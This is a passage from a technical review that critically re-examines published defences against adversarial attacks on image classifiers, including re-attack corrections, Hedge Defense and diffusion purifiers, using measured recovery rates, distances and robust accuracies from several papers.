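| JSMA | 98.7–99.5% | 99.3–99.4% | 99.8–99.9% |
| LocalSearch | 93.7–93.9% | 91.1–91.3% | 98.1–98.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 99.1–100% | 99.7–100% |

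The method also restored at least 97.9% of the labels in a test on spoken commands. Judged by recovery rate alone, it would be one of the most successful defences published.

### Restored labels without reversal

Morimoto and colleagues also published the average lengths of each attack and each correction, and the cosine between the correction and −δ. From these figures, one can estimate a, the fraction of the perturbation that the correction removes. The next table gives the estimates for DeepFool as the second attack, which are approximate because they come from averages rather than individual images.

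| Original attack | Length of δ | Length of c | Cosine of c with −δ | Share of δ removed (a) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, MNIST | 1.801 | 0.317 | 0.438 | 8% | 94.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 0.978 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| BIM, CIFAR-10 | 0.270 | 0.0005 | 0.585 | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| LocalSearch, CIFAR-10 | 5.756 | 0.0194 | 0.008 | 0.003% | 91.3% |
| DeepFool, ImageNet | 0.145 | 0.0004 | 0.780 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
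| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 23.074 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.000005% | 99.7% |

The Carlini-Wagner row shows why the cosine should be reported with the length of the correction. The cosine of 0.978 means that the correction points almost exactly back towards the clean image, but it covers only about a five-hundredth of the distance, leaving 99.8% of the perturbation in place. A report that gave only the cosine and the recovery rate would make this look like proof of reversal.

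For HopSkipJump on ImageNet, the second perturbation barely pointed back towards the clean image. The cosine was 0.005 with FGSM or BIM as the second attack and 0.011 with DeepFool, against a chance level of about 0.0026, yet the recovery rate was between 99.7% and 100%. Restoring these labels therefore did not require reversing the perturbation. These adversarial examples are unusual, though, because their perturbation length of 23 corresponds to a typical change of about 15/255 in every colour value. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that HopSkipJump sometimes failed to find a good adversarial example. The attack still ends by searching for the decision boundary, so its images can be very far from the clean ones yet very close to the correct class.

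(The lengths for FGSM as the second attack are harder to trust. With the listed settings, its shortest step would change each value by 0.001, a total length of 0.055 on CIFAR-10, but the reported averages start at 0.0028.)

All of this fits the explanation that the attacked inputs lay just past the boundary. The BIM perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average length of 0.27, about a quarter of what Liu and Wei measured for attacks that use the full 8/255 limit. The attack software evidently kept the perturbations small, and the paper doesn't compare them with attacks that continue deep into the wrong class. Wu and colleagues' recovery rate of 66% under PGD gives some idea of what would happen with such attacks, but it isn't directly comparable because their classifier was adversarially trained.

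### How far random noise gets

Morimoto and colleagues compared their method with a noise-based defence, which they adapted from one for text. The noise-based defence makes 25 copies of the image, adds noise of a fixed length to each, and takes the majority label. They tried lengths from 0.001 to 10, but did not test random changes of the same length as each correction.

The shortest noise is close enough in length to the corrections to serve as a rough control. For Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, noise of length 0.001 restored 3.8% of the labels. DeepFool's corrections were shorter, about 0.0003, and restored 99.8%. The direction of the correction clearly mattered in this case, even though the correction reversed almost none of the perturbation.

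Noise of length 0.001 restored 63.3% of the ImageNet images attacked with HopSkipJump, so much of that recovery did not depend on the direction of the change. Longer noise also worked well against some other attacks, such as BIM, where noise of length 1 restored 98.8% of the ImageNet images, almost as many as the second attack did. The exception was LocalSearch, where noise restored at most 42.1% of the images on any dataset.

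A majority vote over noisy copies of an image can give a different result from a single random change. If 60% of the copies have the correct label, the vote will usually be right, whereas a single copy would be wrong 40% of the time. If only 40% have it and the rest share the same wrong label, the vote will usually fail. A proper control would use single random changes, each the same length as the correction for that image.

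### Leaving the wrong class for another wrong class

The method stops as soon as the label changes, so meeting its own success criterion shows only that the input has left the class the first attack moved it to. With untargeted attacks, the nearest other class is nearly always the correct one, but this pattern doesn't hold for targeted attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the second attack restored about 96% of the labels when the first was a one-step FGSM attack aimed at the class the model ranked second. The rate fell to 27% for the third-ranked class, 15% for the fourth and, as already mentioned, 12% for the fifth. The average length of these FGSM attacks rose from 1.1 to 9.2, moving the images much further from the originals. Iterative attacks made much smaller changes and were easier to correct. The second attack still restored 85% to 88% of the labels after a Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the fifth-ranked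 class.

Morimoto and colleagues plotted some of the failures in two dimensions. In one, a third class lay between the wrong class and the correct one, and the corrected image stopped in that third class. In another, the image was near the correct class but the gradient led elsewhere.

### What happens to clean images

The method attacks every image the detector flags, so a clean image flagged by mistake loses its correct label. Morimoto and colleagues measured this with the A²D detector, which attacks each input and flags those whose labels change unusually quickly. Accuracy on clean images equalled the share of them that A²D did not flag.

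On CIFAR-10, one version of the detector gave 90.4% accuracy on attacked images and 85.7% on clean ones. A more cautious version gave 74.5% and 96.4%. The selection of images implies that the classifier alone would get every clean image right and every attacked image wrong. If so, the first version improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about one image in seven, and the more cautious version only if they alter more than about one in 22.

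Morimoto and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and the second attack. Such an attacker could look for a perturbation after which the nearest other class is also wrong, which the targeted attacks sometimes achieved by accident. The attacker could also move a correctly classified clean image close to the boundary without crossing it. The detector should flag the image because it is now easy to attack, and the second attack would then push it into a wrong class. The recovery rate wouldn't include this failure, because the first attack never changed the label.

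A third option is to push the image deep into the wrong class. This would make the second attack's path longer and less certain, and it could also defeat the detector, since A²D depends on attacked images lying close to the boundary.

### How Hedge Defense works

Hedge Defense needs no detector. Wu and colleagues designed it to leave clean images mostly unharmed, so it can process every input.

The defence first adds uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to each colour value. It then calculates the loss with each of CIFAR-10's ten classes treated as the correct one, and adds the ten losses together. It uses the gradient of this sum to move each colour value by 4/255 in the direction that increases the sum, while keeping the value within 8/255 of its value in the incoming image. The classifier labels the image after 20 of these gradient steps.

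Wu and colleagues rely on adversarial training to give the wrong classes steeper gradients than the true class. The wrong classes then mostly determine the direction of the second attack, and their scores fall the most.

They illustrate this with a classifier for points on a line, where the correct class is +1 above zero and −1 below it. The following numbers fit their formulas. For points above zero, the learned score is x − 3.3 for class +1 and −10x for class −1. The two scores tie at x = 0.3, so the classifier's boundary is slightly too high. A clean point at 1.2 scores −2.1 for class +1 and −12 for class −1, so the classifier picks +1. An attack of length 1 moves the point to 0.2, where the scores are −3.1 and −2, so the classifier picks −1.

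In this example, raising the loss for both classes means lowering the sum of their scores, −9x − 3.3, so the defence increases x. A step of length 1 returns the point to its original value of 1.2.

The result depends on the true class having the smaller slope. If the slopes are swapped, the learned scores are 10x − 3.3 and −x. They still tie at 0.3, and the attack still succeeds at 0.2. But the sum is now 9x − 3.3, so the defence decreases x and moves the point to −0.8, further from the original. Wu and colleagues state this condition and use it to explain why Hedge Defense sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones.

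### Why the example proves less than it seems to

On a line, a correction can go in only two directions, so one that helps and is as long as the perturbation δ must be exactly −δ. In an image with 3,072 values, a correction can lower the wrong class's score by moving in many directions that are far from −δ.

The example's design also helps the defence, because the slopes change at the true boundary, zero, and not at the classifier's boundary, 0.3. The classifier's gradients therefore mark the correct boundary even where its labels are wrong. If the slopes changed at 0.3 instead, the point at 0.2 would have the steeper slope for its true class, and the defence would push it the wrong way.

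A further difficulty concerns the loss. The example treats each score as a separate loss, but Hedge Defense uses cross-entropy, in which the class probabilities have to add up to 1. With two classes and a probability p for the true one, the sum of the losses is

−log p − log(1 − p).

This sum is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises on both sides. An attacked image with the wrong label has p below 0.5, so raising the sum lowers p further. With only two classes, the gradient steps make the classifier more confident in its mistake, and only the random start or an overly long step could restore the correct label.

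With ten classes, the other eight losses also count. The defence can raise them by increasing the score of either the wrong class or the true one, and it will increase the true class's score if small changes to the pixels raise that score more easily. Wu and colleagues show that the procedure is equivalent to moving the output away from a uniform distribution, in which all classes are equally probable. The formula therefore favours confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

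The case for Hedge Defense therefore rests on measurements. Wu and colleagues estimated the steepness of the loss on images the defence had corrected, and it was generally lower for the true class than for the false one. The opposite was generally true on the few images the defence had spoiled. These results support their condition but don't show how often it holds under an attack designed to violate it.

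### Hedge Defense against noise

Wu and colleagues compared Hedge Defense with uniform random noise under the same 8/255 limit. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for one adversarially trained classifier. The attacks targeted the classifier alone. The worst-case row counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under all nine attacks in the study.

| Attack | No correction | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
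|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92% | 84.69% | 83.99% |
| PGD | 55.83% | 56.03% | 58.99% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, same limit | 54.47% | 58.65% | 69.98% |
| DeepFool | 58.15% | 65.48% | 71.30% |
| AutoAttack | 53.09% | 54.51% | 61.28% |
| Worst case | 53.06% | 53.02% | 56.21% |

Hedge Defense beat uniform noise under every attack, so the direction of its change appears to matter. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the noise is only about 58% as long as a change that moves every input value by the full limit. The gain also depends heavily on the attack, at 15.5 points against the Carlini-Wagner loss but about 3 points against PGD and in the worst case.

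Hedge Defense lost its advantage over noise on a classifier without adversarial training. Accuracy under DeepFool was 74.71% with Hedge Defense and 74.57% with noise, and both left accuracy at 0% under PGD. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' account, since there is no reason to expect such a classifier to be flatter around the true class. The PGD result also means Hedge Defense can't protect an ordinary classifier against an attack that goes past the decision boundary.

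Wu and colleagues then attacked the classifier and defence together, running Hedge Defense at each step and using the gradient at its output, as in BPDA. On another adversarially trained classifier, an attack on the classifier alone left 63.17% accuracy without the defence and 66.38% with it. The attack on the whole system reduced accuracy with the defence only to 65.78%. They concluded that the defence had withstood the attack.

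### The 2022 re-evaluation

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) repeated the evaluation with stronger attacks. They tested nine defences that adjust the image or the network for each input, and compared each with the same classifier without the defence. The perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255. The last column gives each defence's running time as a multiple of the time the classifier takes alone.

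| Defence | What it adjusts | Accuracy before the new attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | Image, to raise the loss for all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Image, to raise confidence in the prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Reverse attack | Image, to make altered copies agree | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
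| AID-purifier | Image, to look clean to a detector network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| One-step purifier | Image, by a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Self-supervised purifier | Image, to make scores for two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Yoon and colleagues' purifier | Image, with noise and a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Stable neural ODE | Features | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
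| Closed-loop control | Activations in each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

Five of these classifiers were already robust. Adding a defence made four of them less robust and left the fifth unchanged. The other four classifiers were weak, and only Yoon and colleagues' purifier added much robustness. That purifier relies on added noise and a model of natural images rather than a second attack on the classifier. Its figure of 33.7% is also an upper bound, from a ten-step attack.

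Croce and colleagues changed the attack on Hedge Defense in three ways. They used a loss based on differences between scores and aimed it at five wrong classes in turn. They shortened the defence from 20 steps to five while computing gradients. They also averaged over four random starts, which Wu and colleagues' attack hadn't done. On the classifier that Wu and colleagues had used for their own informed attack, accuracy was 65.5% when the attack targeted the classifier alone and 59.6% when it targeted the whole system. Without the defence, accuracy was 59.2%. Almost all of the apparent six-point gain had come from using an attack that didn't account for the defence.

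Results for two other classifiers were similar. For one, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.1% against attacks on the classifier alone, but only to 45.8% against attacks on the whole system. Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of Hedge Defense because the official code wasn't available. Their version may differ slightly from the original, but that alone is unlikely to explain accuracy differences of this size.

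### Failed attacks matter too

Croce and colleagues found a flaw that had inflated several of the original results. AutoAttack returns the unchanged image when it fails to fool a classifier, so running it on the classifier alone and passing its output to the defence means that many of the "attacked" images are clean. A failed attack that does change the image leaves it correctly labelled but closer to the decision boundary, where the defence's second attack can easily push it across.

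This effect made a 3.1-point difference to the reverse attack's accuracy, which was 67.0% on images from AutoAttack and 63.9% on images from an attack that always returned its highest-loss attempt. Both attacks targeted only the classifier. Wu and colleagues had noticed that PGD was often more effective than AutoAttack against Hedge Defense, and Croce and colleagues suspect that this effect was the cause.

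The recovery rate leaves out perturbed images from failed attacks, although these made up nearly two thirds of the correctly classified images in Wu and colleagues' PGD experiment. An experimenter should therefore keep these images and report how many of them the defence causes the model to misclassify.

### A defence that cannot restore a label

The anti-adversary method is an extreme case. It takes two gradient steps that make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. Apart from rare numerical errors, this leaves every predicted label unchanged. An attacked image that is already misclassified stays misclassified, so the recovery rate is essentially zero by design.

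The method's own evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%, far above the classifier's own. Croce and colleagues explain that high confidence everywhere flattens the loss, so attacks that rely on gradients or scores can't find a useful direction. They used RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted labels, with 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the method. A simpler attack, which reused adversarial inputs made for the unprotected classifier, left accuracy at 63.7% in both cases.

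A defence's robust accuracy can therefore be very different from its recovery rate. The anti-adversary method had high published robustness but restored no labels. Morimoto and colleagues' method restored over 90% of labels under untargeted attacks but has no published result against an informed attacker.

The reverse attack's inventors described adversarial attacks as reversible, so this defence can also be tested for whether it reverses them. It randomly alters each image, so some of its robustness might come from chance. When Croce and colleagues fixed the random seed, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, three points below that of the classifier alone. If the defence had reliably reversed the perturbations in these attacks, accuracy would have been close to its level on clean images.

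### A later comparison

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) tested Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary method on three newer CIFAR-10 classifiers. They measured worst-case accuracy, counting an image as correct only if it was classified correctly under all nine attacks. Three attacks were run on the defended system, and six were made against the unprotected classifier and reused. Hedge Defense changed worst-case accuracy by −0.33, +0.10 and −0.40 points on the three classifiers, and the anti-adversary method changed it by −0.01, 0 and −0.01. Hedge Defense also lowered clean accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

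Kulkarni and Weng were promoting a rival defence, but their results agree with those of Croce and colleagues, whose study included none. The six copied attacks also explain why the anti-adversary method couldn't gain anything, since an image that fools the classifier alone also fools it when the method is added.

The rival defence classifies the unmodified image twice, the second time using mainly the neurons that matter most for the class predicted the first time. On the same three classifiers, it raised worst-case accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points. The gain depends on random noise in the first pass. On one classifier, worst-case accuracy was 56.12% without any defence, 56.12% with the defence but no noise, 56.14% with noise alone, and up to 57.88% with both. A copied attack makes the first prediction wrong, and the second pass reinforces the error unless the noise corrects that prediction.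 An evaluation with fixed randomness would show how much of the remaining gain depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise.

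## Testing diffusion purifiers

A diffusion purifier alters an image using only a network trained to model natural images, whereas a defence that attacks the input a second time uses the classifier to choose the direction of the change. The purifier adds noise to the image and then removes it, which is intended to remove the attacker's perturbation as well. Nie and colleagues support this approach with two theorems, one about the distribution of all images and one about the distance between a single purified image and its original.

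### The distribution theorem

Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after the purifier has added noise up to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same treatment. The theorem concerns the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is the average of log(p_t/q_t) over images drawn from p_t. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. According to the theorem, the divergence falls as t increases unless the distributions are already equal. Nie and colleagues infer that the noise will "wash out" the perturbations.

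*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) gives a short proof. Adding noise spreads out a density much as heat spreads through a metal bar, and the Fokker-Planck equation describes how fast. When one inserts this equation into the time derivative of the divergence, everything that affects both distributions equally cancels, which leaves

dD(p_t‖q_t)/dt = −½ g(t)² F(p_t‖q_t).

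Here g(t) is the strength of the noise at time t. F is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the two scores, ∇ log p_t and ∇ log q_t. Since an average of squares can't be negative, D can't rise.

*LoRID* (2024), a paper on another diffusion purifier, proves the same result for noise added in separate steps, and notes that the theorem describes purification "at the distribution level". The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular image returns to its original. Suppose the clean data form two equal clusters, one class at 1 and the other at −1, and the attacker moves every point to the opposite cluster. The clean and attacked distributions are identical, so their divergence is zero even before purification, yet every point is in the wrong class.

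The theorem also holds for any two starting distributions, so noise brings the distributions of panda and gibbon pictures closer together. A falling divergence therefore doesn't show whether the noise has removed the perturbation or the features that identify the animal. The *Guided Diffusion Model* paper extends the theorem to the purifier's outputs, and proves that the divergence between purified clean images and purified attacked images falls with more noise and with repeated purification. A purifier that ignored its input and generated a random natural image would bring this divergence to zero, but with ten equally common classes, the classifier would then be right about 10% of the time.

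### What the noise does to a single image

After DiffPure adds noise at its usual setting, a single clean image and its attacked version are still easy to tell apart. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models usually use for colour values, or 0.16 on the 0–1 scale. PGD attacks in Liu and Wei's experiments had an average length of 1.08, which falls to about 1.02 when the purifier scales the image down. The noisy versions of the two images therefore scatter around centres 1.02 apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 along the line between them. Someone who knew both images could tell which one a noisy picture came from about 99.9% of the time.

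The purifier doesn't know the two candidates, so it may still remove the perturbation during denoising, but the noise alone hasn't erased it.

Nie and colleagues' second theorem gives an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. With a chosen probability,

distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + C · √(1/α(t*) − 1) + S · ½ log(1/α(t*)).

C depends on the number of colour values and the chosen probability, and S is twice an assumed limit on the length of the network's estimated score. At t* = 0, α is 1 and the theorem's limit equals ‖δ‖, because the purifier does nothing. As t* grows, the other two terms increase. For a CIFAR-10 image with α = 0.9 and a probability of 95%, the second term alone is about 27 on the −1 to 1 scale, where a typical attack has a length of about 2.2. The theorem therefore allows a purified image to lie much further from the original than the attacked image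 does. Nie and colleagues use the theorem to argue for a small t*. They also show attacked photographs of faces and write that the purified versions match the clean ones, but a visual comparison does not measure the distance between them.

### Measured distances

Liu and Wei measured the distances on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a DDPM purifier with 100 steps in each direction. The next table gives the average ℓ2 distance to the clean image on the 0–1 scale.

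| Change to the clean image | Before purification | After adding noise | After denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, limit 8/255 | 1.08 | 8.98 | 3.65 |
| PGD attack averaged over draws, limit 8/255 | 1.19 | 9.00 | 3.70 |
| Uniform noise up to 8/255 | 1.00 | 8.98 | 3.60 |
| Uniform noise up to 32/255 | 4.02 | 9.70 | 3.82 |
| Uniform noise up to 64/255 | 8.03 | 11.72 | 5.26 |
| Uniform noise up to 128/255 | 16.05 | 17.62 | 9.31 |

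(The paper's own table labels the larger noise levels differently from its text. The levels here follow the text, which fits the measured lengths.)

Purification more than tripled the distance to the clean image for both attacks. Liu and Wei report the same pattern for other versions of the purifier; in one, the distance rose from about 1.15 to about 3.08. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7. Structural similarity also fell on CIFAR-10, although the FID improved.

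The rows for uniform noise are a control. Random noise of the attack's size led to almost the same final distance as the attack, so the purifier isn't responding to anything special about adversarial perturbations. The purifier brought images closer to their originals only when the noise was at least about four times the usual attack limit. Liu and Wei suggest that clean images don't lie at the peaks of the diffusion model's learned density. If so, a purifier that climbs towards a peak will move even a clean image away from where it started.

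### Random draws move the image more than the attack does

Most of this movement comes from the purifier's randomness. That is why the directions in which it moved images correlated weakly across different random draws (0.22) but strongly when the draws stayed fixed (0.93).

Liu and Wei also measured how widely the outputs scatter. They took many slightly perturbed versions of an image, which lay at an average distance of 1.004 from their centre. When they purified every version with the same random draws, the average distance fell to 0.241. With new draws for each version, it rose to 3.282, almost the same as when they repeatedly purified a single unperturbed image.

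The variance of the outputs is the sum of a part due to the inputs and a part due to the draws. Squaring the two distances gives 0.058 and 10.8, so differences between the inputs account for only about 0.5% of the spread. With fixed draws, the purifier shrinks the neighbourhood of an image to a quarter of its radius, but an experimenter who looked only at outputs from fresh draws would conclude that purification expands it.

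### An anchor point plus a compressed perturbation

Liu and Wei combine these results in one formula. Write f_r for the purifier with a fixed set of random draws r. For a small perturbation,

f_r(x + δ) ≈ f_r(x) + Jδ,

where J is the purifier's matrix of slopes. The first term is the anchor point. The second is what remains of the perturbation. Liu and Wei measure the remainder by its compression rate,

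‖f_r(x + δ) − f_r(x)‖ / ‖δ‖.

A rate of 0 means none of the perturbation remains, and a rate of 1 means it keeps its full length. The average rate was 0.231 for uniform noise of up to 8/255.

Under the formula, an attacked image can move away from the clean image while the perturbation shrinks, because the purifier pulls it towards the anchor point rather than the clean image. The anchor point is about 3.6 from the clean image, with or without an attack.

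Almost all of the compression happens during denoising. A single denoising step has the form

x_(t−1) = κ( x_t − γ · e(x_t) ) + fresh noise,

where e(x_t) is the network's estimate of the noise in the image, κ is close to 1, and γ is small. When two slightly different images go through this step with the same draws, the fresh noise cancels. Their difference in any one direction gets multiplied by about κ(1 − γλ), where λ tells how quickly the estimated noise changes in that direction. Away from the data manifold, the network treats a displacement as noise, so λ is large and the difference shrinks. Along the manifold, both images look natural, λ is small, and the difference survives.

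Liu and Wei checked this by following a random perturbation through the denoising steps. The perturbation shrank quickly at first and then ever more slowly, as expected if the steps removed the off-manifold part and left the rest. The real process didn't follow their simple Gaussian model exactly, and they acknowledge that the distribution of images near the manifold may not be close to Gaussian.

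### Robustness with fixed draws

Liu and Wei then tested robustness with the same random draws during the attack and the test. When the draws changed, their DDPM purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% when the attacker averaged each gradient over 15 draws. Accuracy fell to 23.7% with fixed draws. Liu and colleagues found a similar fall with their own DDPM purifier, as described earlier.

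On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.7% with changing draws to 29.5% with fixed ones. This test used only 200 images and relied on BPDA's approximate gradients. Exact gradients would have taken too long, since the CIFAR-10 attacks alone ran for ten days on one graphics processor. The 29.5% is therefore less reliable than the CIFAR-10 figure and probably too high.

Liu and Wei compared the directions of the perturbations to see why averaging over draws helps the attacker so little. Perturbations made for different sets of draws had an average cosine of 0.08 with each other. A perturbation made by averaging over draws had a cosine of 0.17 with one made for the draws in the test. Both values are well above the chance level of 0.018, but a cosine of 0.17 means that only 3% of the averaged perturbation's squared length lies along the most damaging direction for those draws.

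Whether a perturbation fools the undefended classifier depends strongly on its direction. For each of 1,000 images, Liu and Wei gradually turned a random perturbation towards an adversarial one while keeping its length constant. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% when the weight on the adversarial direction rose by only about 0.11. They picture the harmful perturbations as a cap on a sphere, centred on the adversarial direction. A perturbation made for different random draws usually falls outside the cap, so the attack fails even though the purifier hasn't removed the perturbation.

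### Compression and robustness

With the draws fixed, Liu and Wei found that stronger compression was associated with higher robust accuracy. The next table compares three versions of the purifier on CIFAR-10. The "No starting noise" version skips the DDPM purifier's first stage and denoises the attacked image directly. Each cell gives the compression rate for uniform noise, then robust accuracy.

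| Version | 10 denoising steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.552, 0.1% | 0.299, 8.6% | 0.231, 23.7% | 0.201, 35.3% |
| No starting noise | 0.461, 0.6% | 0.248, 18.5% | 0.195, 34.9% | 0.177, 43.0% |
| DDIM | 0.641, 0.1% | 0.364, 2.2% | 0.281, 10.9% | 0.241, 15.6% |

The middle row directly tests whether noise removes the adversarial perturbation. Leaving out the starting noise made the purifier more robust at every setting in the table. So the starting noise isn't what removes the perturbation, though it may still help against an attacker who can't predict it.

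The three versions lie close to a single S-shaped curve, which Liu and Wei explain by how far each image is from the classifier's decision boundary. If the purifier shrinks every perturbation to 0.231 of its length, an attack at the full limit should do about as much damage as an attack at 0.231 of the limit on the classifier alone. They measured the smallest attack that fools the classifier at each anchor point and counted the images that would withstand the reduced attack. The predicted accuracies were 26.0% for DDPM (23.7% measured), 40.9% without the starting noise (34.9% measured) and 10.6% for DDIM (10.9% measured).

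These predictions are good for a method that needs no attack on the purifier, but they may not carry over to other data. On ImageNet, the same method predicts 42.2% for the DDPM purifier. Liu and Wei present their ImageNet predictions for future testing, but their own attack with approximate gradients had already left only 29.5% on what appears to be the same purifier.

### Attacks shrink less than noise

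The compression rates above are for uniform noise. For adversarial perturbations, Liu and Wei measured rates between 0.798 and 0.989, so the perturbations kept about 80% to 99% of their length. A purifier that removes about three quarters of random noise can therefore leave an adversarial perturbation close to its original length.

This seems to conflict with the accurate predictions, which assume that attacks shrink about as much as noise does. A simplified calculation shows how both results can be true. In it, the purifier keeps 20% of any change perpendicular to the manifold and all of any change along it. If 1% of the squared length of uniform noise lies along the manifold, the noise keeps √(0.99 × 0.2² + 0.01 × 1²), or 22%, of its length.

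Now suppose that 3.2% of the squared length of the classifier's gradient lies along the manifold, the share that Shamir and colleagues measured for their CIFAR-10 attacks. An attacker who knows the purifier puts less of the perturbation into directions that the purifier will suppress. In the best ℓ2 attack, about 45% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold, and the perturbation keeps 69% of its length after purification. But the attacker has to put less into many of the directions in which the classifier is most sensitive, so the attack's effect on the margin is only 27% of what an equally long attack could achieve against the classifier alone.

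The purifier in this example protects even with known draws, but it does so by forcing the attacker into less effective directions rather than by reversing the perturbation the attacker chooses. Liu and Wei mention that compression varies with direction as one reason their predictions aren't exact. Because of this variation, a reversal test has to measure the compression of actual attacks. The rate for random noise would greatly exaggerate how much the purifier removes.

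Liu and Wei tested only diffusion models that work directly on pixels, and attacked only those that denoise in separate steps. They left open whether the same account holds for models that work on a compressed representation of the image.

### Does the distance to the original matter?

A defender of purification could fairly object to using ℓ2 distance alone, because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. A purified panda may have slightly different fur and still look like the same panda. This is why purified images are also compared with their anchor points.

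Liu and Wei also measured distance with CLIP, a network trained to match images with descriptions. Its features reflect a picture's content better than raw pixels do. The next table shows how much the DDPM purifier changes the cosine distance between an attacked image's features and those of its clean original. A negative number means purification brought the image closer to the original.

| Denoising steps | Change in CLIP distance | Robust accuracy with fixed draws |
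|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.029 | 0.1% |
| 20 | −0.025 | 1.0% |
| 50 | −0.008 | 8.6% |
| 100 | +0.016 | 23.7% |
| 150 | +0.033 | 35.3% |

With few steps, the purifier brought images closer to the originals in meaning but gave almost no protection. At DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the purified images were further from the originals than the attacked ones were, and robustness kept rising as this distance grew. FID doesn't explain the robustness either. For the version without starting noise, FID worsened from 0.150 at 20 steps to 0.201 at 150 steps, while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

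CLIP is an imperfect measure for such small pictures, and an attack on one network can also disturb CLIP's features. Human comparisons would be more convincing. But the measurements don't support the idea that purification works by restoring what the original picture showed.

Another reply is that the defence doesn't need to recover the original image. A different natural image of a panda would get the right label, and most users of a classifier want only the label. This is a good argument for purification as a practical method, and it fits the anchor-point account well. It also replaces the claim that the defence reverses the perturbation with the claim that it restores the correct output, and whether it does so depends on how the system performs under an informed attack. For some uses, recovering the original matters even when the label is right. If a doctor examines a purified scan, for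 example, a plausible but altered detail could be worse than visible noise.

### Maps of how purifiers respond

Wang and colleagues examined the effect of purification on each colour value. They drew five patterns of random signs and used each to shift every colour value of a clean image up or down by 16/255. They compared the purified versions with the purified clean image. For purifiers that use random draws, they averaged ten runs for each image. They gave each position in the image one of three labels.

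| Label | How the output changed | Wang and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Purified | By no more than 2/255 for all five patterns | The purifier removed the change |
| Smooth | By more than 2/255 and in the same direction for all five, although the input had gone both up and down | The purifier suppressed or redirected the change |
| Sensitive | In any other way | An attacker can still use this position |

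Across filters, JPEG compression and diffusion purifiers, many positions were smooth and fewer were purified. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely reverses perturbations and more often smooths them into a consistent direction.

Their conclusion agrees with Liu and Wei's distances, but the maps are weaker evidence for it than the wording suggests. The changes were random signs rather than attacks, so the maps show how a purifier responds locally to noise. Liu and Wei's compression rates show how different the response to an attack can be. The maps also compare each output with the purified clean image instead of the original, so even a completely purified position may differ from the original.

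Leftover randomness may also have produced some of the smooth regions. All five comparisons for a position use the same baseline, the average of ten purified clean images. If this average is too high by chance, all five outputs will appear to have moved down. If the input patterns had no effect, the baseline and the five other averages would be six equally uncertain numbers. The baseline would then be the highest or lowest of the six a third of the time, making all five outputs seem to move the same way.

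The error matters only if it exceeds 2/255, which it easily could. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 experiment, the outputs for different draws varied by about 15/255 per colour value, so an average of ten runs would still have an error of nearly 5/255. The variation may be different for the larger images that Wang and colleagues used. Using the same draws for the baseline and the comparisons would remove most of the problem.

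### One attack against eight purifiers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attack made for one purifier works on others. They built the attack on a simple DDIM purifier with three denoising steps, using PGD with 40 steps, five draws per step and a perturbation limit of 4/255. They then ran the same attacked images through eight other purifiers. All the purifiers passed their output to the same ordinary ImageNet classifier, which the attacker knew.

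The next table gives the share of 500 images with a wrong label. The middle column is for PGD aimed at the classifier alone.

| Purifier | Clean images | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the DDIM purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
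| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Wang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.4%, which includes a rate of 87.6% on the classifier without a purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. These rates also count images that purification causes the classifier to mislabel even without an attack, but the clean column shows that such errors account for only a small part of the rates.

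In the middle column, DiffPure's error rate is only 1.2 points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. But it failed on nearly two thirds of the images when the perturbations were made through a different, much cruder purifier. SSNI, which adjusts the amount of noise to each image, made the fewest errors on clean images but was the most vulnerable of the five diffusion purifiers to this transferred attack.

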